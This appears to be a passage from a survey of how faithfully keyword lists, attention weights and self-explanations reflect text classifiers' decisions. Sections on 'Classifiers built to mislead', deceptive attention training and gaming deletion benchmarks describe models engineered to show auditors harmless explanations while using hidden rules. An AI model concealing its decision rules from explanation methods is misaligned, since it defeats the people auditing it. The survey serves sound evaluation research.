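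A larger study had less encouraging results. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. They then added each cue to images from other classes, and counted a classifier as dependent on the cue if more than 85% of those images switched to the cue's class. Classifiers for which fewer than 10% switched, for every cue, served as the normal comparison.

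The researchers compared each explanation, a heat map of the important areas, with a map showing only the cue. A score of 1 means the two maps are identical. For hand X-rays with the tag, three gradient methods, including integrated gradients, scored between 0.65 and 0.67 when the classifier used the tag, and still scored between 0.46 and 0.56 when it did not. For the dog photographs, plain gradients scored higher for the normal classifier (0.76) than for the one that depended on the cue (0.71). A highlighted tag was therefore weak evidence that a classifier used it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

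When an image lacks the tag, a heat map cannot highlight it, and keyword lists have the same limitation. For a newsgroup post without a header, LIME could not have listed "Posting", even if the classifier relied heavily on that word in other posts. If the cue is a text's length or sentence structure, there is no word to list.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. On a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), the median rating for a classifier that depended on a planted cue was 4 without explanations and 3 with heat maps. Telling participants about possible cues did not lower the rating of those who saw heat maps. The only group that rejected the classifier, with a median of 2, had been told about the cues and used TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a classifier depends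 on a concept the user specifies. TCAV showed these participants directly whether the classifier depended on the cue, but it can only test for cues that someone already suspects.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective even when the cue is unknown. Words may also be easier to judge than heat maps, because a bright patch could refer to many things, while a word like "Posting" is specific. Still, a keyword list with nothing suspicious in it is much weaker evidence than one that exposes a shortcut.

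### Classifiers built to mislead

Some researchers have built classifiers specifically to produce explanations that look harmless. LIME and SHAP both run the classifier on altered copies of an input, and these copies often look unlike genuine inputs. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. A classifier that recognises the copies can apply one rule to them and another to real cases.

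The shop could do this with its reviews. Its program could label complete reviews by "but" and "returned", and switch to "died" whenever it receives a fragment such as "great battery days". Nearly all of LIME's copies are fragments, so "died" would come first in the list for the headphones review. Customers would see a sensible reason that had played no part in the decision.

*SHLIME* (2025) looks for ways to make such attacks harder. Because of these attacks, an auditor cannot rely on LIME or SHAP alone if the developer has a motive to conceal a rule. The attacks don't show that ordinary classifiers contain hidden rules. An honest developer's classifier may also treat fragments differently from complete texts, because it was trained only on complete texts.

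### The dispute over attention

Networks use attention weights to combine information from different words, so these weights seem to offer a more direct view of their decisions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this mainly on LSTMs with an attention layer. They first compared how attention and gradients rank the words, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.37 for long film reviews and about 0.1 for posts about hockey and baseball. For a simpler network that handles each word separately before averaging, it was at least 0.65 in every classification task.

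Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights of trained networks while leaving everything else the same. In one negative film review, the network had originally given "waste" the most weight. The output stayed at 0.01 when new weights emphasised "was" instead. They argued that the two words could not both be responsible, so highlighting either would be misleading. However, when a network had found signs of diabetes in a hospital record, changing the weights usually did change the output, probably because a few words were decisive.

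Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with gradients but objected to the altered weights, which Jain and Wallace had calculated separately for each document instead of taking them from a trained network. They also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false. Some of the tasks, they found, hardly needed attention. Giving every word in a news article equal weight lowered the F1 score only from 96.4% to 96.0%, so other weights could be expected to work too.

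As a fairer test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions while distributing attention differently. This worked in several tasks, although the weights usually could not differ as much as Jain and Wallace's. They then tested a simple network that looks at one word at a time, using different sets of attention weights. On film reviews, it reached an F1 score of 90.5% with the original LSTM's weights, 88.8% with weights it learned itself, and 70.0% with weights from a network trained to distribute attention differently. They concluded that ordinary attention weights contain real information about the words, but conceded that their results should worry anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation".

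Neither side knew which words the LSTM actually used. Jain and Wallace pointed out that an LSTM mixes information from neighbouring words before the attention layer, so a network that attends to "was" may still be using "waste". The simple network shows that words with high weights help to predict the label but, like Blanke and Papadopoulou's decision tree, it doesn't show whether the LSTM relied on those words.

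*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) came closer to settling the matter by training networks to give little attention to words they still used. Unlike Jain and Wallace's altered weights, these were the networks' actual weights, and people found the resulting explanations believable. So a low attention weight does not prove that a word had no influence. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) predicted that the wider debate would continue.

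### Known influences on large language models

BERT and LSTMs are now old technology, and large language models can generate explanations of their own decisions. Several recent experiments test these explanations by introducing a known influence on the model's decisions, although most do not involve ordinary text classification.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 imaginary people, each of whom always chose between items of one kind, such as flats or refrigerators. Each person had random preferences for five attributes, such as a flat's ceiling height. The training data contained 5,000 choices but never stated the preferences. The researchers worked out from each model's new choices how heavily it weighed the attributes, then asked it to report those weights.

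The correlation between actual and reported weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. The models could not guess the weights before this training, so common sense does not explain the result. After further training on accurate reports about half of the people, the correlations for the other half rose to about 0.75. The reports contained information about the models' decisions, but a correlation of 0.75 leaves more than 40% of the variation in the weights unexplained.

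The comparison has to use the weights a model learned, which may differ from those the researchers tried to teach it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), which also gives models random preferences, therefore defines faithfulness as the correlation between a model's reports and its decisions, whether or not training succeeded.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a design that is easier to apply to text. It inserts a cue into the input and records whether the decision changes and whether the model's explanation mentions the cue. It measures faithfulness as the correlation between the two. If an inserted word changes 20 of 100 decisions, and the model mentions it in 16 of those 20 cases and in 8 of the other 80, the correlation is 0.66. Mentioning every inserted word would not raise the correlation, because the mentions would not distinguish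 the words that changed decisions from those that didn't. The study also trains models by rewarding them for mentioning a cue if and only if it changes the decision.

The measure can be unfair when cues overlap. Inserting "returned" into a review that already contains "but" doesn't change the label the shop's classifier gives, so an explanation that mentions "returned" would count as unfaithful even though the classifier's rule uses that word.

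A model may also repeat a hint only to reject it, so searching for the hint's words can overestimate faithfulness, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out. The study used another language model to judge whether the first had presented a hint as a reason. The judge agreed with human annotators in 80% of cases, but only 36% of the acknowledgements it reported were real, and it missed 69% of the real ones.

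*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides more favourable evidence. Other models tried to predict a model's behaviour with and without its explanations. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the best ones corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Larger models gave better explanations within one family, but there was no clear trend among commercial models. The explanations were therefore informative overall, but this does not establish that any particular word in them affected a decision.

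*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own decision would change, and checked whether it did. Larger models succeeded more often, and their edits were more likely to target the evidence people had marked. When the prompt guided the models with a rationale, the edits were smaller and closer to human judgement but changed the decision less often.

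## Removing the keywords and classifying again

Planting a cue requires training a special classifier, so it cannot show which words an existing classifier used for a particular document. To find that out, one can remove the keywords from the document and run the classifier again. If the label depended on them, it should change or at least become less certain. Most automatic tests of faithfulness work this way.

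### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label, and proposed two measures that researchers still use. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the label's probability after removing the keywords. Sufficiency is the fall after removing everything else:

comprehensiveness = p(label | whole text) − p(label | text without the keywords)

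sufficiency = p(label | whole text) − p(label | keywords only)

According to *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a faithful list should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Sufficient keywords get a low sufficiency score, which is slightly confusing, and some researchers reverse the sign.

The invented shop's classifier gives the headphones review a score of 0.9 for "negative", which we can treat as a probability. It gives 0.1 to any text without "but" or "returned". Five possible lists then score as follows:

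| Keywords | Probability without them | Probability with only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| headphones, battery, sound | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| returned | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| died, battery, returned | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| but, returned | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| but, returned, died | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |

The text-only list in the first row scores badly on both measures. "Died, battery, returned" has perfect sufficiency because it contains "returned", but its comprehensiveness is zero because "but" is still in the review after those words are removed. Using only one of the measures would therefore be misleading. The irrelevant word "died" in the last row doesn't lower either score, and a list of every word in the review would also score perfectly, so comparisons are fair only between lists of similar length.

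Sufficiency also depends on how the classifier treats an empty text. If it gave a blank text 0.8 for "negative", almost any keyword list would seem sufficient for a negative label. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) therefore rescales both measures, using a blank input as the baseline for sufficiency. It also compares the labels after deletion with the classifier's original labels instead of the correct ones, which matters when the classifier is wrong. For example, a happy customer might write "small but brilliant" and the classifier might label the review negative. If deleting "but" corrects the label, accuracy rises, even though "but" was the right keyword to explain the mistake.

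*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) found that words people mark as evidence do not necessarily do well on these measures, using classifiers ranging from logistic regression to transformers. The paper points out that this conflicts with researchers' use of human rationales as the standard for good explanations, since a list that resembles them may have poor sufficiency and comprehensiveness. There is no conflict if researchers use human rationales only as a standard for plausibility.

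### Offensive comments without their keywords

*Unsupervised Evaluation of Explanations for Hate Speech Classification in Portuguese* (Carvalho, Gonçalo Oliveira and Silva, 2026) reports a deletion test on a dataset of 7,000 Instagram comments, half of them offensive. Two annotators had marked the words that made each offensive comment offensive. One of the classifiers tested was XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The table shows its F1 score after different deletions, and how much the deleted words overlapped with the annotators' words. The overlap is the number of words in both lists divided by the number in at least one.

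| Words removed | F1 score | Overlap with human-marked words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | – |
| SHAP's keywords | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| LIME's keywords | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Human-marked words | 0.52 | – |
| Random words | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Random words that nobody had marked | 0.64 | 0.09 |

Deleting SHAP's keywords hurt classification the most, yet those keywords overlapped less with the words annotators chose as rationales than random words did. LIME's keywords overlapped moderately with the annotators' choices, and those of most other methods overlapped weakly.

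The size of SHAP's advantage is less certain, because the strategies did not remove the same number of words. The clearest case is the study's other tree-based classifier, a random forest. Its F1 score fell to 0.40 without the words SHAP selected and to 0.60 without randomly chosen words, but SHAP removed an average of 11.9 words per comment and random deletion removed 4.2. Since the comments averaged 12 to 15 words, SHAP left very little text to classify.

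For XGBoost, the reported average number of words removed is 4.2 for SHAP, LIME and random deletion, and 5.5 for the annotators. However, each F1 score in the table is the lowest from several settings. The SHAP score comes from deleting every word that SHAP rated at least 0.1, and the random deletion score comes from deleting up to seven words. The averages may not describe these settings, so it is unclear how many words were removed to get SHAP's F1 score of 0.42.

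Another problem is that Carvalho and colleagues counted a comment as non-offensive by default when a strategy deleted every word. An emptied offensive comment therefore changed its label automatically, and an emptied non-offensive comment was automatically correct. Short comments could often be emptied, and the default favours whichever strategy deletes the most words. The human-marked words were also at a disadvantage because they existed only for offensive comments, so the non-offensive half stayed intact.

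LIME can be judged more fairly by comparing its keywords with random words. Deleting up to seven words per comment lowered the random forest's F1 score by at least 28 percentage points when the words came from LIME and by 19 when they were random. This is good evidence that LIME found words the classifier used. But because random deletion also lowers F1 considerably, a fall in F1 means little without a random baseline.

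Carvalho and colleagues also compared the two annotators. Removing the first annotator's words lowered XGBoost's F1 score to 0.52, and removing the second's lowered it to 0.57. They suggest that the first annotator was better at identifying the relevant words. But this annotator marked more words, and removing more words would also lower the score further.

### Deletion curves for hospital notes

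One can also delete words one at a time instead of as a fixed list, starting with the highest-ranked, and plot the label's probability after each step. A good ranking makes the curve fall early, so the area under it is small. For the headphones review, the probability is 0.9 for the complete text, then 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 as "but", "returned", "battery" and "days" are deleted in that order. The average of the five values is 0.42. With the order "headphones", "battery", "sound", "great", the probability stays at 0.9.

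In *TT-XAI*, Miok, Škrlj and colleagues (2025) used deletion curves to test whether text-only keywords can improve LIME. A transformer predicted from hospital discharge summaries whether a patient's stay had been longer than the median. The 467 summaries were for patients with kidney stones, and many were over 6,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long. Ordinary LIME deletes words anywhere in a note. The modified version deleted only words from a prepared set, which contained up to 512 key phrases from a text-only method and medical terms from a separate program. The set excluded dosages and frequencies.

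Across 20 correctly classified long stays, the average area under the curve was 0.668 with the keyword-focused version and 0.742 with ordinary LIME, so the focused version seems to have found words that mattered more. But the difference is modest, and without any measure of how much it varied between patients, a few unusual notes could account for it.

The result is plausible because testing fewer candidate words reduces noise. Ordinary LIME considers every word in the note, so it could have chosen the same words. But it has to estimate thousands of effects from a limited number of altered copies, so some unimportant words will get high scores by chance. Here, the text-only keywords determined only which words to test. The ranking came from the classifier's responses, so the keywords did not explain anything by themselves.

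However, focused LIME cannot find a cue outside the prepared set. If the classifier relied on a hospital's standard phrases or on dosages, that set might exclude the words that mattered.

### Retraining without the keywords

The tests so far delete words and then run the same classifier again. Another design also deletes the words from the training data and trains a new classifier, which answers a different question. Suppose the invented shop removes "but" and "returned" from all 1,000 reviews. Its old classifier now labels every review positive, so all 400 negative labels change. A new classifier trained on the shortened reviews could learn to use "died", which is still in 100 negative reviews and only 24 positive ones. That word alone would reproduce 676 of the 1,000 original labels. The new classifier's success would show that the remaining text contains information about the label, but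 the old classifier never used that information.

Alsaid (2026), in *Assessing the Performance of AI Models in Misinformation Detection*, used this design on posts about the war in Ukraine. The posts fell into six classes of "social noise", content that may be true but adds little to a discussion, such as posts that signal loyalty to a group. Each class had its own defining keywords, 102 across all six. Alsaid trained six classifiers, then removed all the keywords from the posts and retrained the classifiers. Alsaid also used LIME to estimate how much of each original classifier's decisions came from the keywords, measured as their share of the total weight of its 20 most influential words.

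| Classifier | Accuracy with keywords | Accuracy after retraining without them | Keywords' share of LIME weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (a transformer similar to BERT) | 97.2% | 88.7% | 16.9% |
| Convolutional network | 96.7% | 87.1% | 22.4% |
| XGBoost | 95.6% | 86.3% | 10.4% |
| Random forest | 91.7% | 83.8% | 16.1% |
| AdaBoost (another set of decision trees) | 79.9% | 68.6% | 10.2% |
| LSTM with attention | 96.9% | 16.7% | 15.8% |

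Alsaid concludes that four of the classifiers, which kept about 90% of their accuracy, rely on context and not just on keywords. The retraining results do not establish this, because the original RoBERTa might have relied heavily on the keywords, and the retrained one might have learned to use other words only because the keywords were gone. The results do show that the classes can be told apart without the keywords.

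The fall in accuracy is more informative than the accuracy that remains. If the original RoBERTa had not used the keywords, a well-trained classifier should have done just as well without them. The new version's accuracy was 8.5 percentage points lower, which suggests that the original used at least some of the keywords. Part of the drop may instead come from shorter training, since the new version made only three passes through the data and the original made five.

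The results for individual classes fit this reading. Keywords mattered most in "Norms and Beliefs" by two quite different measures. LIME attributed 60% of RoBERTa's weight in that class to keywords, and the F1 score fell by 13 percentage points after retraining without them, the largest loss of any class. In the three classes where keywords had less than 2% of the weight, the score fell by 6 or 7 points.

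LIME and retraining give sharply different results for the LSTM. Keywords received a slightly smaller share of the LIME weight for the LSTM than for RoBERTa, but when the LSTM was retrained without them, its accuracy fell to one in six, the level of guessing. Alsaid takes this as a sign that the LSTM depends strongly on keywords. However, its F1 score of 0.0476 is exactly what a classifier gets if it assigns every post to the same class when there are six classes of equal size. Even AdaBoost reached 69% on the same posts, so the LSTM's training may have failed. Repeating the training with other random starting values would help show whether it did.

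Miok and colleagues did the opposite and trained a transformer on the extracted key phrases alone. With up to 512 tokens per patient, it reached an F1 score of 0.77, compared with 0.67 for a transformer trained on the original notes. The key phrases from a whole note fit within that limit more easily than the note itself, which may explain much of the improvement. Like Blanke and Papadopoulou's decision tree, the key-phrase transformer does not show which words a classifier trained on complete texts would use.

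### Texts with holes

The main objection to deletion tests is that they give the classifier texts unlike anything in its training data. With "but" and "returned" deleted, the headphones review ends with "I them". If the classifier's output changes, the deleted words may have been important, or the classifier may have reacted to the broken sentence.

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, showed that neural networks can behave strangely on fragments of text. They repeatedly deleted the word that seemed least important, as long as the network's answer stayed the same. One network classified the sentence "Two man is dancing on the street" as contradicting a description of a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street. When only "dancing" was left of the sentence, the network still classified it as a contradiction, with a confidence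 of 0.71. Another network correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a paragraph about Tesla. When the question was reduced to "did", the network gave the same answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

By the formula above, the keyword "did" has a sufficiency of 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, which is better than the perfect score of 0, but nobody could guess the question from that word. Crowdworkers' score on questions of this type fell from 81% with the complete question to 32% with the shortened one. Workers also preferred the shortened texts to randomly shortened ones only about half the time.

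Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, saying that training never taught the networks to be uncertain about nonsense. In some cases, though, a network may keep its answer when most of the question is removed because it never relied on the question. The paragraph may have contained only one likely answer, for example. The deletions would then have revealed a real shortcut. High confidence on a fragment is consistent with both explanations.

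A word's importance can also change abruptly as other words are deleted. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important at the next, although only an unimportant word had been deleted in between. A deletion curve based on the original ranking may therefore, after a few steps, no longer show the effect of removing the most important remaining words.

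Some deletions make a text less like ordinary writing than others do. In *Sentence-Based Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) deleted either one sentence or the same number of scattered words from 10,000 Wikipedia passages. They compared BERT's embeddings of the shortened passages, as a set, with those of the originals. The distance between the two sets was 8.6 after deleting scattered words and 4.1 after deleting a sentence. With RoBERTa, even deleting a sentence produced a detectable difference.

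In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) connected this problem to the scores from deletion tests. They took ready-made BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for the same four tasks, ranked the words of each text with integrated gradients, and replaced them in that order with a marker for unknown words until the label changed. In a film review containing "The beautiful images and solemn words", replacing "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered the probability of a positive label from 99% to 72%, but replacing more words raised it back to 95%. The ranking was sensible, but the label never changed, so the explanation got the worst possible score.

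The two transformers also responded very differently to the deletions. On Wikipedia comments, BERT and RoBERTa detected toxic language about equally well, with F1 scores of 90.3% and 90.7%, but RoBERTa kept its original label throughout the deletions for 86% of the comments and BERT for only 9%. Crothers and colleagues point out that more than 90% of these comments were harmless, and deleting words from a harmless comment will hardly make it toxic. Keeping the original label may therefore be a strength of RoBERTa rather than a sign that its explanations are less faithful. The same applies to the non-offensive half of the Instagram comments, where even a perfect keyword list would probably not reverse many labels.

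Crothers and colleagues still consider deletion tests meaningful for comparing explanations of the same classifier, but they reject using the scores to decide which of two classifiers is easier to interpret. They also warn that some tests resemble the explanation methods so closely that one explanation merely validates another. LIME, for instance, estimates what happens when words are missing, so it has an advantage in tests that delete words.

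Removing keywords and classifying again can also test methods that explain without deleting anything. In *PLEX*, Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva (2025) trained a small network to predict a word's LIME or SHAP score from BERT's embeddings. Removing the words this network scored highest lowered accuracy about as much as removing the top words from LIME and SHAP. This is useful evidence that the faster method works, but its scores imitate those of LIME and SHAP, so they probably share LIME's advantage.

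### Better scores with the same predictions

Deletion tests depend on how a classifier treats damaged texts, so a developer can improve the scores by changing only that treatment. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) did this by adding a detector that distinguishes damaged texts from intact ones. On reports of medical trials, the comprehensiveness of attention-based keywords rose from 0.13 to 0.61, while the F1 score for the task stayed at 58.2%. The comprehensiveness of randomly chosen keywords rose from 0.05 to 0.65, which is higher than any genuine method had scored without the detector.

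The principle is the same as in the classifiers built to fool LIME. Honest developers have no reason to use it, but a less deliberate change can also affect the scores. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) trained a transformer to identify alleged violations in judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, with an added training penalty meant to reduce social stereotypes. The penalty did not make the predictions fairer or less accurate, but the sufficiency of SHAP's keywords became worse in all five training runs. A control with shuffled word pairs, unrelated to stereotypes, had the same effect.

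El Kacemi and colleagues interpret this as a loss of faithfulness, which it could be if the penalty made the classifier combine words in ways that SHAP captures less well. But the penalty might instead have changed how the classifier responds to isolated words, while its use of complete judgments stayed much the same. Sufficiency alone cannot distinguish these possibilities because it always compares a complete text with a fragment.

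### Training on damaged texts and rewriting the gaps

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that tests should use altered texts that could have appeared in the classifier's training data. Researchers can achieve this by changing either the training or the texts.

Feng and colleagues continued training networks that were already trained, using both normal examples and shortened ones, and rewarded uncertainty about the shortened ones. Accuracy on complete texts barely changed, but more words now had to remain for the networks to give the same answers. The shortened questions about paragraphs grew from an average of 2.3 words to 5.0, and the shortened sentences in the contradiction task from 1.5 to 2.2. The improvement is incomplete, since two words are rarely enough for a person to judge whether there is a contradiction.

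Retraining a classifier to handle missing words properly works best if the developer does it before release. An auditor who retrains someone else's classifier this way gets a valid test of the new version, which may rely on different words from the version in service. Retraining on texts without the keywords also prepares a classifier for their absence, but it has the same drawback, because the new classifier isn't the one that made the decision.

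Deleting whole sentences leaves the classifier unchanged and does less damage to the text. Rychener and colleagues based an explanation method on this. With ten altered copies per text, it identified the important sentence more than twice as well as LIME did. However, a sentence is a coarse unit for a keyword list. Removing "I returned them" from the headphones review would not change the label, because "but" is in the other sentence, and it would not show which of the three words to list.

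Fluent rewriting can preserve both the classifier and the detail. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use a large language model to fill the gaps that LIME would leave. The procedure for each text is:

1. Choose which words to keep and which to replace.
2. Have the language model fill the gaps with new words, leaving the kept words exactly as they were. In half of the 20 versions, the new words should preserve the predicted label, and in the other half they should push it towards a different one.
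3. Run the classifier on the new versions.
4. Fit a linear formula, as in LIME, to find out how much each original word contributed.

For the headphones review, one version might read "The headphones sound great, and the battery lasts for days. I recommend them." This is a normal review, so if the label changes, broken grammar is less likely to be the cause.

Mihaila and colleagues evaluated the method on 150 texts by checking whether it ranked human-marked words above the others. A random order would score 0.5. The method scored 0.68 on film reviews and 0.63 on hateful and offensive posts, while ordinary LIME scored 0.51 and 0.34. These are clear gains in plausibility. Mihaila and colleagues also describe them as gains in fidelity, but agreement with human-marked words does not measure fidelity. When XGBoost classified the Portuguese comments, SHAP's keywords agreed with the annotators less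 than LIME's did, yet deleting SHAP's keywords lowered the F1 score more than deleting LIME's. A deletion or replacement test with the same BERT classifiers would show whether the new rankings are also more faithful.

Such a test is useful because the language model chooses the new words by its own standard of what makes a text positive or hateful, which is probably close to the annotators'. If it consistently changes "died" and "returned" together, the formula may attribute part of the effect of "returned" to "died".

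Replacing a keyword also requires choosing a new word, which deleting it does not. Changing "returned" to "kept" reverses the meaning, while changing it to "sent back" preserves it. If the output of the shop's classifier changes with both replacements, the classifier depends on the word itself. If it changes only with "kept", the classifier may depend on the meaning. One fluent version is therefore not enough to distinguish these cases, but a few well-chosen ones can reveal more than any deletion.

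When none of these remedies is practical, a random baseline still helps. Deleting the same number of random words from the same text damages it in a similar way, so if deleting the keywords has a larger effect, that is evidence that they mattered. The comparison is imperfect because random deletions include more words such as "the". Matching the words by type as well as number would make it stricter.

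### Testing the keywords that a language model reports

Deletion tests are especially useful for self-reported keywords because they need no access to the model's internals. But they must also work with models that return no probabilities and sometimes refuse to classify an incomplete text. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* uses such refusals to test the keywords. A model classifies a text and lists the words without which classification would be impossible. A program replaces these words with a marker for redacted text, and the model classifies the result in a new session, where it cannot see its earlier answers. The instructions mention the redactions and allow the answer "unknown". If the model can no longer classify the text, its keywords count as faithful.

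The paper tested Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models on four tasks and found no consistent pattern. The largest Llama 2 model gave faithful keywords for simple questions about where someone was and for judging whether one text followed from another. It did badly on film reviews, where the much smaller Mistral model was by far the best. Rewording the instructions made little difference for the large Llama 2 model, so the wording probably didn't cause its failures. The paper acknowledges that these failures don't prove the model cannot explain itself, because some other prompt might work.

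The test is hard to pass on long texts. A film review may contain a dozen words that each reveal the writer's opinion. A model that correctly names the five it relied on most would fail, because the other seven still reveal the opinion. The test is easier to pass on questions about someone's location, since only the person and the place matter. This difference could account for some of the variation between tasks. A model might also pass merely because it sees many redactions and answers "unknown". Redacting the same number of random words would show how often that happens.

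The researchers considered whether the marker itself might confuse the models. They also asked the models to redact the texts themselves, and the large Llama 2 model's results were nearly identical. They take this as a sign that the marker caused no problems, because the model had produced it. But both versions contain the marker, so it could have had the same effect in each.

Carvalho and colleagues ran a newer test on Llama 3 and Gemma 3. They told each model which label it had given a comment and asked it for the words that justified that label, in order of importance. When they deleted these words, Llama 3's F1 score fell from 0.82 to 0.61 and Gemma 3's from 0.87 to 0.65. Asking for expressions as well as single words made almost no difference.

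The study concludes that the language models are unreliable explainers, partly because their F1 scores after keyword deletion were further from chance than those of the tree-based classifiers after random deletion. This comparison is unfair because the language models started with higher scores. They lost 20 to 23 percentage points, slightly more than the 18 or 19 that the tree-based classifiers lost. Llama 3 lost this much after the removal of only 2.5 words per comment on average, while random deletion removed 4.2.

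These figures do not show that the self-reported keywords were faithful, either. The keywords were mostly content words, and deleting an insult from a short comment would change the output of many classifiers, whether or not they could explain their decisions. A model could pass this test by listing words that any reader would find offensive. Testing whether its report adds anything would require deleting random words from the same comments, then words chosen by a different model, and rerunning Llama 3 or Gemma 3 each time. If the other model's keywords had the same effect, the self-report would contain no special information about the decision.

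## Whether the same keywords return with another training run or another method

A keyword that comes up every time someone repeats the extraction seems more credible than one that comes up once. But what a changed list means depends on what the analyst changed:

| What changes | What stays the same | What a different list can mean |
|---|---|---|
| The method's random choices | Document, classifier and method | At least one list is inaccurate |
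| The training run | Document, method and type of classifier | The method made an error, or the new classifier relies on other words |
| The method | Document and classifier | A method made an error, or the two methods measure different things |

Suppose the shop replaces its fixed rule with a program that learns from labelled reviews. After one training run, the program might respond to "but" and "returned", and after another to "died" and "returned". Both versions label the headphones review negative, but they use different pairs of words to do so. A faithful method would list "but, returned" for one version and "died, returned" for the other. A method that gave the same list for both would be wrong about at least one of them.

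### The same method on the same classifier

With fixed settings, integrated gradients returns the same scores every time, but LIME's scores vary because it makes altered copies of the text by deleting words at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) ran LIME 100 times on newsgroup posts and recorded the top three words each time. For one post, the same meaningful words kept coming back, while for another the words were uninformative. Using more altered copies makes the lists steadier, but *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) found diminishing returns when it varied their number between 1,000 and 7,000. This is typical of random sampling, where halving the error usually takes four times as many samples.

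Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured the same problem for SHAP on tabular data instead of text. In one example, where a classifier refused an applicant a loan, SHAP's top three features were the loan amount, the applicant's existing credit lines and the length of the loan. A second run on the same classifier and applicant gave savings, checking account and credit history. On a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, two runs ranked different features first in 43% of comparisons for one neural network. On two smaller datasets, the top feature stayed the same in about 96% of runs. The scores changed little, but a small change is enough to reorder features whose scores are nearly equal.

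Part of this randomness came from the 100 records that SHAP used to fill in missing values. Deleting words avoids this step, but the software still has to sample combinations of words to delete.

An analyst can make any of these methods repeatable by fixing the random numbers, but this hides the error in the list without reducing it. Hwang and colleagues found a similar problem when they replaced the random records with a summary of typical ones. The runs agreed much better, but for the 45,000 borrowers the scores were three to eight times as far from those based on the full training data as with random records.

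Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, list instability among LIME's weaknesses for hospital notes. They infer it from LIME's random sampling and did not repeat runs to measure it. They also removed LIME's top ten words one by one from the same 467 discharge summaries that TT-XAI used. Removing the first one or two words changed the classifier's confidence a lot, but after the third or fourth it changed little. If the remaining words matter about equally little, their order could easily differ from run to run.

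The same study found that the classifier could be confident about incoherent text. The researchers wrote a short note about a woman with chest pain and had LIME make 500 damaged copies. The classifier gave 86 of them a probability above 0.75 for a long hospital stay, including one that ended "Labs: CK-. : for nitroglycerin". The researchers did not report the probability for the intact note, so it is unclear how much the damage changed the prediction. This problem is separate from instability, and using more copies would not solve it.

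### Training the classifier again

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, trained pairs of transformers that differed only in the random starting values of the layers added for classification. The two models in each pair gave the same label to between 88% and 98% of the test documents. For each of these documents, the researchers listed the quarter of the words ranked highest by the explanation method for each model, then calculated the share of all listed words that were on both lists. This overlap averaged 56% for integrated gradients, 65% for SHAP and 68% for plain gradients. Two random quarters would overlap by about 14%.

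Such an average can hide large differences. Both versions of one classifier gave a positive label to a sentence that calls a film a "deftly wrought suspense yarn". The top words for one version included "substance", "rather" and "coloring", while the top words for the other included "heart", "suspense" and the two halves of "deftly". Only "at" and "yarn" were on both lists.

The differences were larger still in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a French transformer 200 times to distinguish news from opinion articles, then selected 100 versions with practically the same accuracy. They explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network and divides it among the words without any random step. The correlation between explanations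 from different versions was about 0.13 for one short news text and 0.38 for another. On an article about a parliamentary motion, two versions emphasised punctuation and conjunctions, while a third emphasised "parties", "government" and "European Union".

Bogaert and colleagues give the example of an automated court judgment. If equally accurate versions of a system would give a defendant quite different reasons, presenting only one set of reasons is partly arbitrary. As an alternative, they used a logistic regression based on 19 linguistic features, such as the share of adjectives. It gave the same explanation after every training run but was 89% accurate, compared with about 95% for the transformers.

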